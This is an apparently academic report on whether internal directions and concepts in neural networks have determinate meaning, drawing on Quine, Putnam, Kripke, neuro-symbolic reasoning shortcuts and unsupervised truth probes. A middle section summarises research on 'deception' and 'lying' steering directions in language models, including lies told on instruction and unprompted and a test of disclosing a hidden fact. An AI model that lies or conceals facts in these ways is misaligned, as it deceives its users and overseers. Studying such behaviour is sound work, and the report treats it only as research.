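A researcher with two equivalent models can also find the map that relates them. She has both sets of vectors, so she can compute the matrix from as many independent contexts as there are dimensions and check it on the others. Nobody can do this for two interpretations of a whole language, because the objects assigned to the words are not stored anywhere for comparison, and any description of them uses words that can themselves be reinterpreted.

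### Freezing the token vectors

An automorphism leaves the predicates as they were, and we can ask for its equivalent in the toy models by requiring the second model to use model A's token vectors. With "of" as the reference token, the differences are (2, 1) for "mat" and (2, 0) for "sofa" in both models. If (a, b) is a context's vector in model A and (u, v) is its vector in the second model, the same probabilities require

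2a + b = 2u + v
2a = 2u

and so u = a and v = b. The linear freedom has gone. The same holds for any model that meets the diversity condition, because a matrix that leaves a spanning set of vectors in place leaves every vector in place.

Likewise, the only automorphism of the world of two rabbits and a hen is the map that moves nothing. But unlike fixing the extension of "rabbit", fixing the vector for "mat" at (1, 1) does not settle which things the word is true of. The token could be true of mats, of trees, or of nothing, and the probabilities would be the same. An interpreter who sees that a direction raises the score of "lie" and concludes that the direction has to do with lying is relying on what "lie" means in her own language.

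Suppose someone proves, from assumptions that hold for real systems, that any two models with the same probabilities have exactly the same vectors, with the coordinates in the same order and on the same scale. A researcher then finds that the first coordinate is high for texts that contain a lie. Let P be a permutation that swaps some texts for others and leaves numbers and coordinates alone, and call the text that P assigns to a given text its proxy. Now let "contains a lie" be true of the proxies of the texts it used to be true of, and let "is high for" relate the coordinate to the proxies of the texts it used to be high for. The researcher's sentence is still true, and so is the theorem if its own words are reinterpreted in the same way. Because P leaves every vector unchanged, no restriction on vectors can rule out this reinterpretation. The theorem would therefore fix the vectors without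 settling what the researcher's label refers to.

Conversely, a great deal of freedom in the vectors is no evidence that what they stand for is indeterminate. Two people's brains presumably differ in detail, yet both people can refer to rabbits if anyone can.

### The hole argument

Philosophers of physics have debated a similar case. In general relativity, a field called the metric determines how the points of spacetime are related, including whether light could travel from one to another. If you take a solution of the theory's equations, pick a region (the "hole"), and smoothly slide all the fields over the points inside it, leaving everything outside unchanged, you get another solution that no observation can distinguish from the first. John Earman and John Norton used this in 1987 to argue against the view that the points exist independently of the fields. Anyone who holds that view seems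 to have to accept that the two solutions describe different situations, though nobody could tell them apart, and that the laws do not determine what happens in the hole even given everything outside it.

Some philosophers have called the hole argument a special case of Putnam's argument. Cheng and Read, following Oliver Pooley, disagree in *The Hole Argument and Putnam's Paradox*. Suppose points A and B are spacelike separated and points C and D are timelike separated. Putnam would swap the referents of "A" and "C" and of "B" and "D", then exchange the extensions of "spacelike separated" and "timelike separated" to match. Every sentence keeps its truth value, and the points themselves don't change. In the hole argument, the names keep their referents and only the fields move. "A and B are spacelike separated" can then be true in one solution and false in the other, so the two solutions at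 least appear to describe different situations.

By this test the linear freedom of next-token predictors belongs with the hole argument. The first entry of the example context is 2 in model A and 3 in model B, so "The first entry is 2" is true of one model and false of the other, with no change in the meaning of its words. A physicist can answer Earman and Norton by saying that the two solutions describe one situation twice. An interpreter can't say this about two networks with the same outputs, because she can inspect both and find different numbers. She can still choose to attribute to a representation only the features that all equivalent models share, such as which steps are parallel.

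Cheng and Read concede that the hole argument becomes an instance of Putnam's if the names refer to points in the mathematical model instead of points in spacetime. They consider this a purely formal manipulation, and the two arguments differ again once the mathematical points represent physical ones. The table at the start of this section has the same limitation, since its rows match as algebra but no longer match once we consider what a coordinate stands for.

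### Vehicles and contents

Philosophers of neuroscience distinguish a representation's content, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is the physical pattern that carries it. Mace's *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* uses the example of a frog whose neurons respond to flies. The activity could be about flies, food or small moving black dots. Even if everybody agreed on flies, the vehicle could still be the individual spikes (the neuron's electrical pulses), a train of spikes with a certain shape, or the rate of firing.

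Scientists usually show that a pattern is real by finding it again in another animal or with another instrument, which requires knowing which similarities count. Mace describes how neuroscientists get around this problem by coarse-graining, which means smoothing the spike trains or averaging over a group of animals until the patterns match. She thinks this is good enough for neuroscience but does not establish that the brain uses the resulting patterns, since averaging may lump different vehicles together or produce one that isn't there. *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* distinguishes blurred boundaries, as when nobody can say exactly which neurons belong to a group, from competition between candidates, as when a memory might be stored in molecules, in synapses or in groups of neurons. Mace calls both problems epistemic, meaning they are gaps in our knowledge. In this report's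 terms they are cases of underdetermination, despite the word "indeterminacy" in her title.

Identifiability theorems are about vehicles. People who study trained networks can read every activation and change one while holding the others fixed, which Mace says no one can do in a brain. But they still have to find the same vehicle again in another network. For two models with exactly the same probabilities, the theorem gives a rule for doing this, which neuroscientists lack. The matrix A maps a steering vector from one model to the other, and A⁻ᵀ maps a probe.

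Without such a rule, a label on a single unit may carry little information about anything beyond one network. The online note *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a network in which unit 37 represents "Nonna Anna's face", although completely equivalent networks exist in which no single unit does. It would be luck that training produced the network with the convenient unit. The example assumes that networks with nonlinear units have something like the freedom of linear ones, which the note treats as a hunch. For the last representation of a next-token predictor, the theorem of Roeder and colleagues establishes that freedom.

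Quine and Putnam's arguments concern content, and they would apply to unit 37 even if it turned up in every network ever trained.

### Training on text about reference

A developer might hope to settle content by adding text about it to the corpus, such as dictionaries or thousands of sentences like "The word 'lie' refers to statements that the speaker believes to be false". When philosophers proposed constraints on reference, Putnam answered that a constraint was just more theory, and the same answer might also apply to the added text.

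The new sentences change the distribution and therefore the vectors. They might also reduce the linear freedom, since if the vectors of the old texts did not span the space, the vectors of the new texts might span the rest. But the new sentences are also strings, and an interpretation that reassigns "refers" along with "lie" makes all of them true. Putnam's answer is therefore correct about the content of the added sentences.

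Something about the corpus might still fix reference. Lewis distinguished a constraint from a sentence that describes it, and the constraint holds or fails to hold whatever anyone writes. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) contends that training text is already suitably related to the world, because its strings have natural histories that connect them to their referents. If so, even a corpus with no sentences about reference has this connection, and a dictionary would only add more strings with the same kind of history.

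### Rival labels and new inputs

Most disagreements about labels can be tested. Suppose that a direction in an image classifier gives high readings for pictures of dogs. One researcher labels it "dog", and another labels it "furry animal in photographs". They agree about the pictures they have looked at, but they make different predictions about a photograph of a cat and a pencil drawing of a dog. They can test these predictions by running both pictures through the classifier. If they had instead chosen "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" for some direction, they would make the same predictions about every picture, so no such test could decide between the labels.

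Putnam's permuted labels are safe from refutation only as part of a reinterpretation of everything a researcher says, whereas an ordinary rival label changes one word and leaves the rest of her language in place. In the actual world cats* are cherries, so if she labels a direction "cat*" and keeps the usual meanings of her other words, she predicts high readings for pictures of cherries, and a low reading for one such picture would refute her. To protect the label, she has to reinterpret "is a picture of" as well, so that an ordinary picture of a cat counts as a picture of some cherry, and then do the same for her other words.

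This gives a practical way to sort disputes over labels. If two labels predict a different reading or a different effect of steering for some input, with the words for inputs, readings and outputs held fixed, the dispute is at worst a case of underdetermination. Otherwise, no experiment with the network will settle it, and only an argument about reference could.

### A direction labelled "deception"

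Researchers have published many directions with labels like "deception", "lying" or, for the opposite sign, "honesty". *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) uses a typical procedure. The experimenters gave a language model the same material under two prompt templates, one of which they called the liar condition. They used the main axis of difference between the two sets of activations as their steering vector, and in one experiment they described it as capturing strategic deception in moral dilemmas. But the activations reflect every difference between the templates, so several labels fit the vector equally well.

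| The model's answer | "False" | "Meant to deceive" | "Told to lie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake | high | low | low |
| A lie that nobody asked for | high | high | low |
| A lie that the prompt asked for | high | high | high |
| A true but misleading answer that nobody asked for | low | high | low |

Any two of these labels disagree about at least two of the rows, so a researcher who can collect such answers can choose between them. Some of the differences seem to show up in the activations. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) plots a model's internal states along their two main axes of variation, and truthful answers, honest mistakes and lies fall in different places. A direction that followed falsehood would group the mistakes with the lies, while one that followed intent would group them with the truthful answers.

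The choice of label also affects what to expect from steering. If v marks the instruction to lie, subtracting it may stop a model from obeying such instructions without affecting the lies it tells unprompted. This is a reason to test instructed and unprompted lies separately. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) does so, scoring the steered answers for coherence as well as deception and comparing each vector with six random directions.

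A label can describe a direction's readings correctly and still be wrong about what steering with it does. In *Rift* (2026), the direction separated lies from honest answers across different model architectures with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen lie had a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest answer 93% of the time. Adding the direction appeared to turn honest answers into lies in all eight cases when the test was only whether the correct word had disappeared. When the experimenters read the answers, they found incoherent, story-like text, with "Harmony" in place of "Mercury" and "Snowfall" in place of "Everest". Subtracting the direction from lying runs restored the truth in none of eight cases. The samples are small, but checking only for the missing word would have wrongly supported the label.

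Comparing a direction with random ones is another safeguard, since any large enough push will change what a model writes. In one test, *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) steered a model along a probe's direction in 27 scenarios and measured how far it disclosed a hidden fact. Average disclosure changed by +0.02 with steering one way and −0.09 with steering the opposite way. Two random directions produced changes between −0.06 and +0.04, and all the confidence intervals included zero. The probe's label may be a good one for reading the model's internal state, but this test doesn't support using it to describe the effect of steering.

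A label can also go wrong when a researcher carries it from one model to another. Squires and Ravikumar warn that the same intervention on an extracted concept can be a different intervention on the underlying features if the extraction differs. Suppose somebody labels the first coordinate of toy model A "deception", assumes the label also fits the first coordinate of toy model B, and sets that coordinate to zero in both.

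| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Context vector before | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Context vector after | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Probability of "mat" after | 58% | 24% |
| Probability of "sofa" after | 21% | 9% |
| Probability of "of" after | 21% | 67% |

The two models gave identical probabilities before the intervention. After it, the most likely token was "mat" in one and "of" in the other, because model B's first coordinate is the sum of model A's two coordinates. This ambiguity is about the vehicle, and we can remove it using the matrix that relates the models.

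Another ambiguity is harder to classify. The labels "meant to deceive" and "written the way people write when they mean to deceive" apply to the same rows of the table above. Some experiments could help to choose between them, such as testing whether the reading stays high when the model quotes a liar, or whether it rises when a falsehood would help the model finish a task. But it is not obvious that any set of such experiments would be decisive. The difficulty seems to come from the phrase "meant to", since people disagree about what it would be for a language model to mean to do something. That problem would exist even if every word had a determinate reference.

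The labels "v marks deceptive answers" and "v marks undetached parts of deceptive answers" predict the same readings, because a text contains a deceptive answer if and only if it contains such a part. If adding v makes the model produce deceptive answers, it also makes the model produce their parts, and a judge will give the outputs the same scores under either label. Reinterpreting "deceptive", "reading" and "output" to match a permutation of all texts also leaves the activations, tokens and scores in the researcher's files unchanged. A philosopher who insists that v stands for whole answers rather than their parts therefore needs a reason from outside those files. An engineer who wants a model to lie less can ignore these alternatives, because none of them would lead her to steer differently.

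## Trained systems that fit their data under the wrong labels

Researchers usually attach a label like "deception" to a direction after training, but in a neuro-symbolic model, engineers write the labels before training. A neural network in such a model turns an input, such as a photograph, into values for a list of named concepts, and logical rules turn those values into an answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training data usually consist of photographs and the right answers, "stop" or "go", because paying people to mark the concepts in every photograph is expensive. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still gets every answer right, so training doesn't correct it.

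A network takes a reasoning shortcut when its answers are right and obey the rules but the concepts behind them are wrong. The mistake matters when someone reuses the network with different rules. If the new rules let an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, a network that labels pedestrians as red lights would let the ambulance drive at pedestrians.

### Swapping 0 and 1

Suppose a network reads two handwritten bits in a picture as c1 and c2. The rule is y = c1 XOR c2, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Now suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

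| True bits | Right answer | Network's reading | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In the world of two rabbits and a hen, the sentences kept their truth values because "chases" got a new extension to match the moved names. Here the engineers leave the rule unchanged. The swap preserves every answer because XOR depends only on whether the bits differ, so the swap is an automorphism of the rule and the rule needs no reinterpretation. With the rule y = c1 OR c2, the same swap would change the answer for two zeros from 0 to 1.

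Some models learn the rule along with the concepts, and a wrong rule can then compensate for wrong concepts. A network that swaps 0 and 1 can learn "not both" in place of "or", since at least one of the true bits is 1 exactly when the swapped bits are not both 1. Marconato and colleagues call wrong concepts or wrong rules that fit the answers "joint reasoning shortcuts", and say that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. They are the closest that trained systems come to Putnam's permutation, but they are still a case of underdetermination, because anyone can show the network a picture of a 0 and see which label it outputs.

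### Which assignments survive training

Write g for the true concepts in an input, α(g) for the network's reading of them, and β for the rule. A reading fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data

The map α doesn't have to be one-to-one. Quine pointed out that merging two objects is harmless if nothing in the theory depends on the difference between them. Likewise, a network that treats both (0, 0) and (1, 1) as (0, 0) always gives the right XOR.

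Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved that the number of possible shortcuts is the number of maps from true concepts to learned concepts that still give the right answers, minus one for the correct map. They assumed that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. Suppose the network can learn any map and every combination of concepts occurs in the data. When M combinations share an answer, the network may read each of them as any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. In the XOR task, two combinations give 0 and two give 1, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 maps, and 15 of them are shortcuts. When the task is to add two digits from 0 to 9, the ten pairs that add up to 9 alone contribute a factor of ten billion.

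Adding examples of the same kind doesn't reduce these numbers, because the data already contain all the combinations. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) concludes that training a network with this much freedom can recover the true concepts only if just one combination gives each answer.

The number of shortcuts falls if one network has to read each digit separately. In the XOR task, the only shortcut left is the swap of 0 and 1. In the addition task, the number left depends on which sums are in the data. Suppose there are only two training examples, 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and 3 and 2 with the answer 5. The network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding two more examples, 5 and 5 with the answer 10, and 5 and 3 with the answer 8, removes every shortcut. The network must then read 5 as 5, so it must read 4 as 4 and 3 as 3, and therefore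 2 as 2.

### Names added afterwards

An engineer might accept whatever concepts the network learns and name them later. She would show it pictures whose contents she knows, record its output for each, and rename the outputs to match. If it always outputs 8 for a picture of a 4, she would rename that output "4".

Marconato and colleagues explain that this works only if the network has identified the true concepts up to their order and a one-to-one change in the values of each. Of the 16 maps for the XOR task, four are one-to-one: the correct map, the one that swaps 0 and 1, the one that exchanges the two bits, and the one that does both. The engineer can undo any of these by renaming. The other twelve merge at least two combinations. If the network reports (0, 0) for two zeros and also for two ones, she can truthfully label that output "the bits are the same", but renaming can't recover which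 bits were in the picture, because the output doesn't contain that information.

Marconato and colleagues think a network is unlikely to happen to learn concepts that can be recovered in this way. They suggest training it with an objective that discourages merging concepts, then renaming the concepts it learns. One such objective, a reconstruction penalty, requires a second network to redraw the input from the concepts. If the first network reports the same concepts for two zeros and two ones, the second can't redraw both correctly. But the penalty doesn't prevent the first network from swapping 0 and 1, and the renaming still requires some pictures with known contents.

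### What the remedies achieved

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues compared three ways of combining a network with rules. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that imply an answer, Semantic Loss penalizes a network for breaking the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. They trained models of each type until they had 30 that fitted the data almost perfectly. In a task about the parity of three bits, all of these models had learned shortcuts. In digit addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and all the Logic Tensor Networks had learned them, although every pair of digits was in the data. When they made the models process each concept separately, no model learned a shortcut in either task.

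The counting condition predicts this for digit addition. Two copies of a digit d add up to 2d, so a network that assigns both copies the same value has to assign each the value d.

In a harder version, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can read even digits as odd ones and still get the sums right because, for example, 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 are both 12. All the models already processed the digits separately. The table gives their F1 scores, which measure how accurately they identified the concepts on a scale from 0 to 100.

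| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for concepts | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The entropy term rewards a network for using all the concept values about equally often. Without a remedy, the models scored between 85 and 99 on the sums and almost zero on the digits. No single remedy was enough, and the combinations that worked for two of the methods left the third below 50.

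Learning a second rule helped more. In another experiment, models that saw three pairs of digits scored 0 on the concepts if they learned only to add, between 38 and 78 if they learned only to multiply, and at least 98 if they had to do both.

The choice of examples still matters when a model has to give both the sum and the product of two numbers. The 2026 overview wrongly claims that this requirement leaves only the intended reading of its two training examples, 4 and 5, and 3 and 2. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets 9 and 20 for the first example, because order doesn't affect sums or products. An example like 5 and 5 would rule out this swap.

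The driving data are photographs of real traffic, which are harder than digits. They have 21 concepts and four possible actions. Without concept labels, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding the labels raised its concept score to 60.5 and lowered its action score to 68.2. Marconato and colleagues note that some of the labels needed for turning left were wrong.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed by using a few labelled examples of each concept as prototypes and classifying new inputs by their similarity to these prototypes. If the concepts form well-separated clusters, one labelled example per concept limits the shortcuts as much as labelling all the data would. The 2026 overview reports that this method works for digits but does not remove the shortcuts from the driving data.

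Another approach shows where the shortcuts are without removing them. Engineers train several networks on the same data, encourage them to differ, and compare their labels. If the networks label green lights the same way but differ on which photographs show a red light and which a pedestrian, the data don't determine the labels for red lights and pedestrians. Groups of 5 to 10 networks were enough in practice. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do determine a label, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

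In all of these tasks, the wrong labels were a case of underdetermination. There was a fact about what made the network report a red light, and finding it took labelled examples, a second rule or better-chosen data. Quine could still ask what the people who wrote the labels mean by "pedestrian", but he could ask the same question if the network had made no mistakes.

### A direction for truth

Researchers who look for a "truth" direction in a language model face a similar problem, and for a time some hoped to solve it without any labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search. They turned each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". A probe p assigns each text a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability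 that the answer in it is true. If x⁺ and x⁻ are the model's representations of the two texts, the loss for the question is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

and training minimizes the average over all the questions. The left term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything, and the right term penalizes that. The pair 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

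A perfect truth probe, p, gives 1 to the true answer and 0 to the false one, and has zero loss. The opposite probe, 1 − p, swaps these values and also has zero loss. For a linear probe, swapping them means reversing the direction. The method therefore cannot determine which output means "true" and which means "false", much as the XOR task cannot determine which value is 0 and which is 1.

One question with a known answer settles this. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) also mentions that Burns and colleagues had a method that needs no known answers and relies on conjunctions, which are sentences joined by "and". <br>

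Swapping the labels "true" and "false" turns "and" into "or", because a conjunction of a true and a false statement is false but would count as true under the reversed labels. Quine thought that a linguist could test a translation of "and" without settling what the words refer to. Researchers still use human labels to measure the probe's accuracy, as *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* describes.

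### Any feature will do

Burns and colleagues reported that, across six models and ten sets of questions, their probes were 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly. They argued that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. But in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions meets this condition.

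Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for instance 1 if the question mentions an animal. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The left term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The right term is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe's output for a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is h. So a probe that detects only whether the question mentions an animal has zero loss. With ten questions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such probes, and only two of them match the correct answers or reverse all of them.

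The theorem allows the probe to be any function, but probes in practice are linear and can use only what the model's representations make available. This narrows the choice of probe, but not always by much. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out that the problem is underconstrained when there are fewer data points than features.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. In one, they added "banana" to some prompts and "shed" to the others, and the unsupervised methods tended to find that difference instead of the answers. To do this, a probe has to give a high number to "Yes" with "banana" and to "No" with "shed", which is the XOR pattern again. In another, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods picked up her opinion. Their explanation is that the methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.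 This would also explain the earlier successes, if truth was the most prominent feature in those sets of questions.

The method needed a correction for this from the start. The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe that detects only this difference also has zero loss. Burns and colleagues removed the difference by subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) extends this by first sorting the texts into clusters, to remove other prominent features as well. Somebody still has to decide which features are distractions, because the loss doesn't determine that.

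The toy models needed different vectors for reading a feature and for steering it, and *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws the same distinction for contrast pairs. The direction that separates true answers from false ones may differ from the direction that leads from x⁺ to x⁻.

Farquhar and colleagues' examples are also cases of underdetermination. When Alice is wrong about something, a researcher who knows the answer can check whether the probe follows the truth or her opinion. This becomes difficult when nobody knows the answers, which is the situation the method was meant for. Even then, not knowing the answer doesn't mean there is no fact about it.

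### Labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues searched for labels directly instead of using a probe. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. Giving every example the same label would score well on that measure, so the method also penalizes logical contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one sum correct. They then fine-tuned the model on the labels the method had found. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems and on a test of common misconceptions, the fine-tuned model did as well as one trained on the correct labels, and it did better than one trained on labels from crowdworkers.

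This is a much stronger result than those for contrast-consistent search, but coherence alone cannot explain it. A consistent theory can be false, and Alice's opinions would also predict one another if they were consistent. The extra information comes from the pretrained model, which was trained on a great deal of text in which people call things true, false, correct or wrong. The labels are words of this kind, so the symmetry between a feature and its reverse is broken before the search begins.

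Wen and colleagues tested whether the method could recover a preference they had made up, for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the pretrained model made that preference stand out. A few examples labelled by someone who held the preference would have supplied the missing information.

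## Causal constraints on what a direction refers to

Many philosophers think that contact with things settles what words refer to, much as an engineer can check whether a network classifies every 0 as a 1 by showing it a picture of a 0. On a causal theory of reference, "rabbit" refers to rabbits because rabbits stand in the right causal relation to people's use of the word, while the proxies that a permutation would substitute for them do not. If a direction stood in a similar relation to lies, or to French texts, it might refer to them in the same way.

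### Baptisms and chains

Saul Kripke sketched the best-known causal theory in *Naming and Necessity*. On his account, somebody gives a thing a name, by pointing at it or describing it, and other people then learn the name from one another. In his example, a man knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist and would have trouble telling him apart from Murray Gell-Mann. When the man says "Feynman", he still refers to Feynman, because a chain of conversations links his use of the name to Feynman. Kripke thought that anyone who joins the chain must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

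Kripke gave a similar account of words for kinds. People could introduce "gold" as the name of the substance found in nearly all of the items over there, and the word would refer to that substance even if nobody knew its chemistry. Putnam defended a similar view in 1975 with an imagined planet, Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Putnam held that the word still refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that people on each planet have been calling "water".

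Michael Devitt added that speakers connect a name with its bearer many times, not only when they introduce it. Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. On his account, a name can change its bearer by accident, as "Madagascar" did when foreigners mistook the name of part of the African mainland for the island's name.

### Which cause, and under what description

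A rabbit is never the only cause of somebody's saying "rabbit". The light that bounced off the animal, the pattern on the speaker's retina and the rabbit's mother are causes too. Devitt's repeated contacts rule out some of these as the referent, since a person who strokes a rabbit in the dark uses the word without any light from the animal, and different rabbits have different mothers. Repeated contacts don't rule out the surface of a rabbit, which was also present on every occasion.

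Even if we settle on the animal as the relevant cause, the animal somebody pointed at when introducing the word was at once a rabbit, a mammal, and a collection of undetached rabbit parts. To name the kind *rabbit*, the speaker had to be pointing at it *as* a rabbit, and the causal relation between the animal and the word does not determine whether they were. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as".

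Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, gives a version of the problem for "water". He argues that to explain why one thing is so rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them. The history of "water" on Earth involves H₂O but not XYZ, so it can explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. It can't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every event in that history that involved H₂O also involved oxygen. Ostertag considers whether ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, but chemists don't reserve the word for pure H₂O either. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a flask will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, while a chemist running an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes may not.

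Oxygen seems to be an easy case, though, because nobody would call a tank of pure oxygen "water". A causal theorist can use this fact if they allow speakers' dispositions to use a word to help determine what it refers to. It doesn't help with undetached rabbit parts, since nobody will ever come across one without a rabbit.

Causal descriptivism, as Lewis called it, puts the missing information into a description, so that "rabbit" refers to whatever kind of animal usually causes people to say "rabbit". As with his detective's descriptions, this works only if the other words in the description, here "animal" and "causes", already refer.

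This limitation matters less to someone who labels directions. Her words "cause" and "lie" belong to English, so if English words refer, she can use them to stipulate that v stands for whatever usually causes its high readings. But then she is only describing how she has decided to use a label, which doesn't show that the direction would stand for anything if she had never looked at it.

### Words that arrive with a history

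*Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, applies the causal theory to language models by comparing two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants at a picnic happen to form the letters in the sand. In the other, Luke, a logic student who has read only this one sentence about Peano, repeats it in a text message. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved the theorem. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because it traces back to him. A language model that learns from the same sentence has no experience of Peano either, but Luke's case suggests that it doesn't need any, since its training text consists of strings that people were already using to refer.

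Mandelkern and Linzen stop short of concluding that the model's words refer. Kripke's condition may require at least an implicit intention, of the kind we attribute to young children, to use a word as the community does, and they leave open whether a language model can have such an intention. Ostertag agrees that the words would refer if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require them, but he has doubts about both possibilities.

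Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model can refer to things without having intentions. He thinks Kripke's condition is meant to guarantee continuity between earlier and later uses of a name. People achieve this by intending, when they learn a name, to use it as others do. After that they only have to avoid deciding to use it differently, since nobody forms a new intention every time they say "Obama". A model achieves continuity because its engineers built it to use words as they are used in its training texts. Koch extends the argument to words for natural kinds, like "gold", and for social kinds, like "money".

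Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that training uses texts as data about which words follow which, rather than as sentences, much as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak because he grants that the program has no introspection. The analogy is also imperfect, because someone who counts words doesn't go on to use them. But the objection points to a gap in Koch's argument. Training rewards a model for reproducing patterns of words, and this preserves reference only if the patterns distinguish different referents. For example, Tom Jones is the name of both a Welsh singer and the lyricist of *The Fantasticks*. If a person writes a sentence that mixes up facts about the two men, her intention can determine which of them she is writing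 about, but nothing in a model's design seems to determine this when a model writes the sentence.

Wheeler instead thinks that a model's names refer because of how it was designed. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and a bank's computer sends a message addressed to "Samuel". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, but the name refers to the one who filled in a form, because the bank's programmers designed the system to write to its customers. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true temperature without intentions because somebody designed it to. Wheeler concludes that ChatGPT's names refer because its designers meant it to give true answers and their design succeeded. On this view, an exact duplicate that came about by accident, with no designers and no human texts behind it, would refer to nothing.

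### From the word to the direction

A model's internal directions may not refer, even if its output words do. A model can take over the use of a word like "Peano" because people were using it long before any model learned from their texts, but the 212th coordinate of a vector had no earlier use to take over.

The toy models A and B show why the words alone cannot determine what a direction refers to. If the two models learned from the same texts, the words in their outputs have the same history, and the models assign those words the same probabilities. But a label that is right for the first coordinate of A will usually be wrong for the first coordinate of B. An interpreter who wants to rely on the words has to connect them to the coordinates, for example through the scores. Adding (1, 0) to the context vector in either model raises the scores of "mat" and "sofa" by 1 and lowers the score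 of "of" by 1. From this she learns which words the vector promotes, but not what it stands for. A vector that raises the score of "lie" might have to do with deceit, golf, or words that rhyme with "pie".

Wheeler's account does better with the neuro-symbolic models discussed earlier. Their engineers wrote "pedestrian" beside one of the network's concepts and meant it to report pedestrians, so a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights has made a mistake and is not just using the label in its own way. But nobody intended a direction that a researcher finds after training to represent anything. If it doesn't match her label, the label is inaccurate, but the direction hasn't malfunctioned.

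Koch also adapts Evans's theory to models, and this version comes closer to their internals. Evans was concerned with the beliefs that speakers associate with a name. Koch suggests that the corresponding information in a model is statistical data about the words that surround the name, and that the name refers to the dominant source of what the human writers believed. If a researcher could find the part of a model that stores the information about Peano, she would have some reason to say that this part is about him. Her reason would rest on a causal connection between Peano and something inside the model, not only on the history of a word.

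### Tracking and selection

Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990 by imagining trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each unknown symbol leads only to others. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same problem for language models, asking whether a model's vectors can mean anything independently of the people who interpret them. They argue that some can, even in a model that has learned only from text, and that giving a model images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They do not claim that such a model understands anything.

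Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, a critical article whose journal issue bears the date 2023 although it cites work from 2026, restates their argument as two conditions on an internal state:

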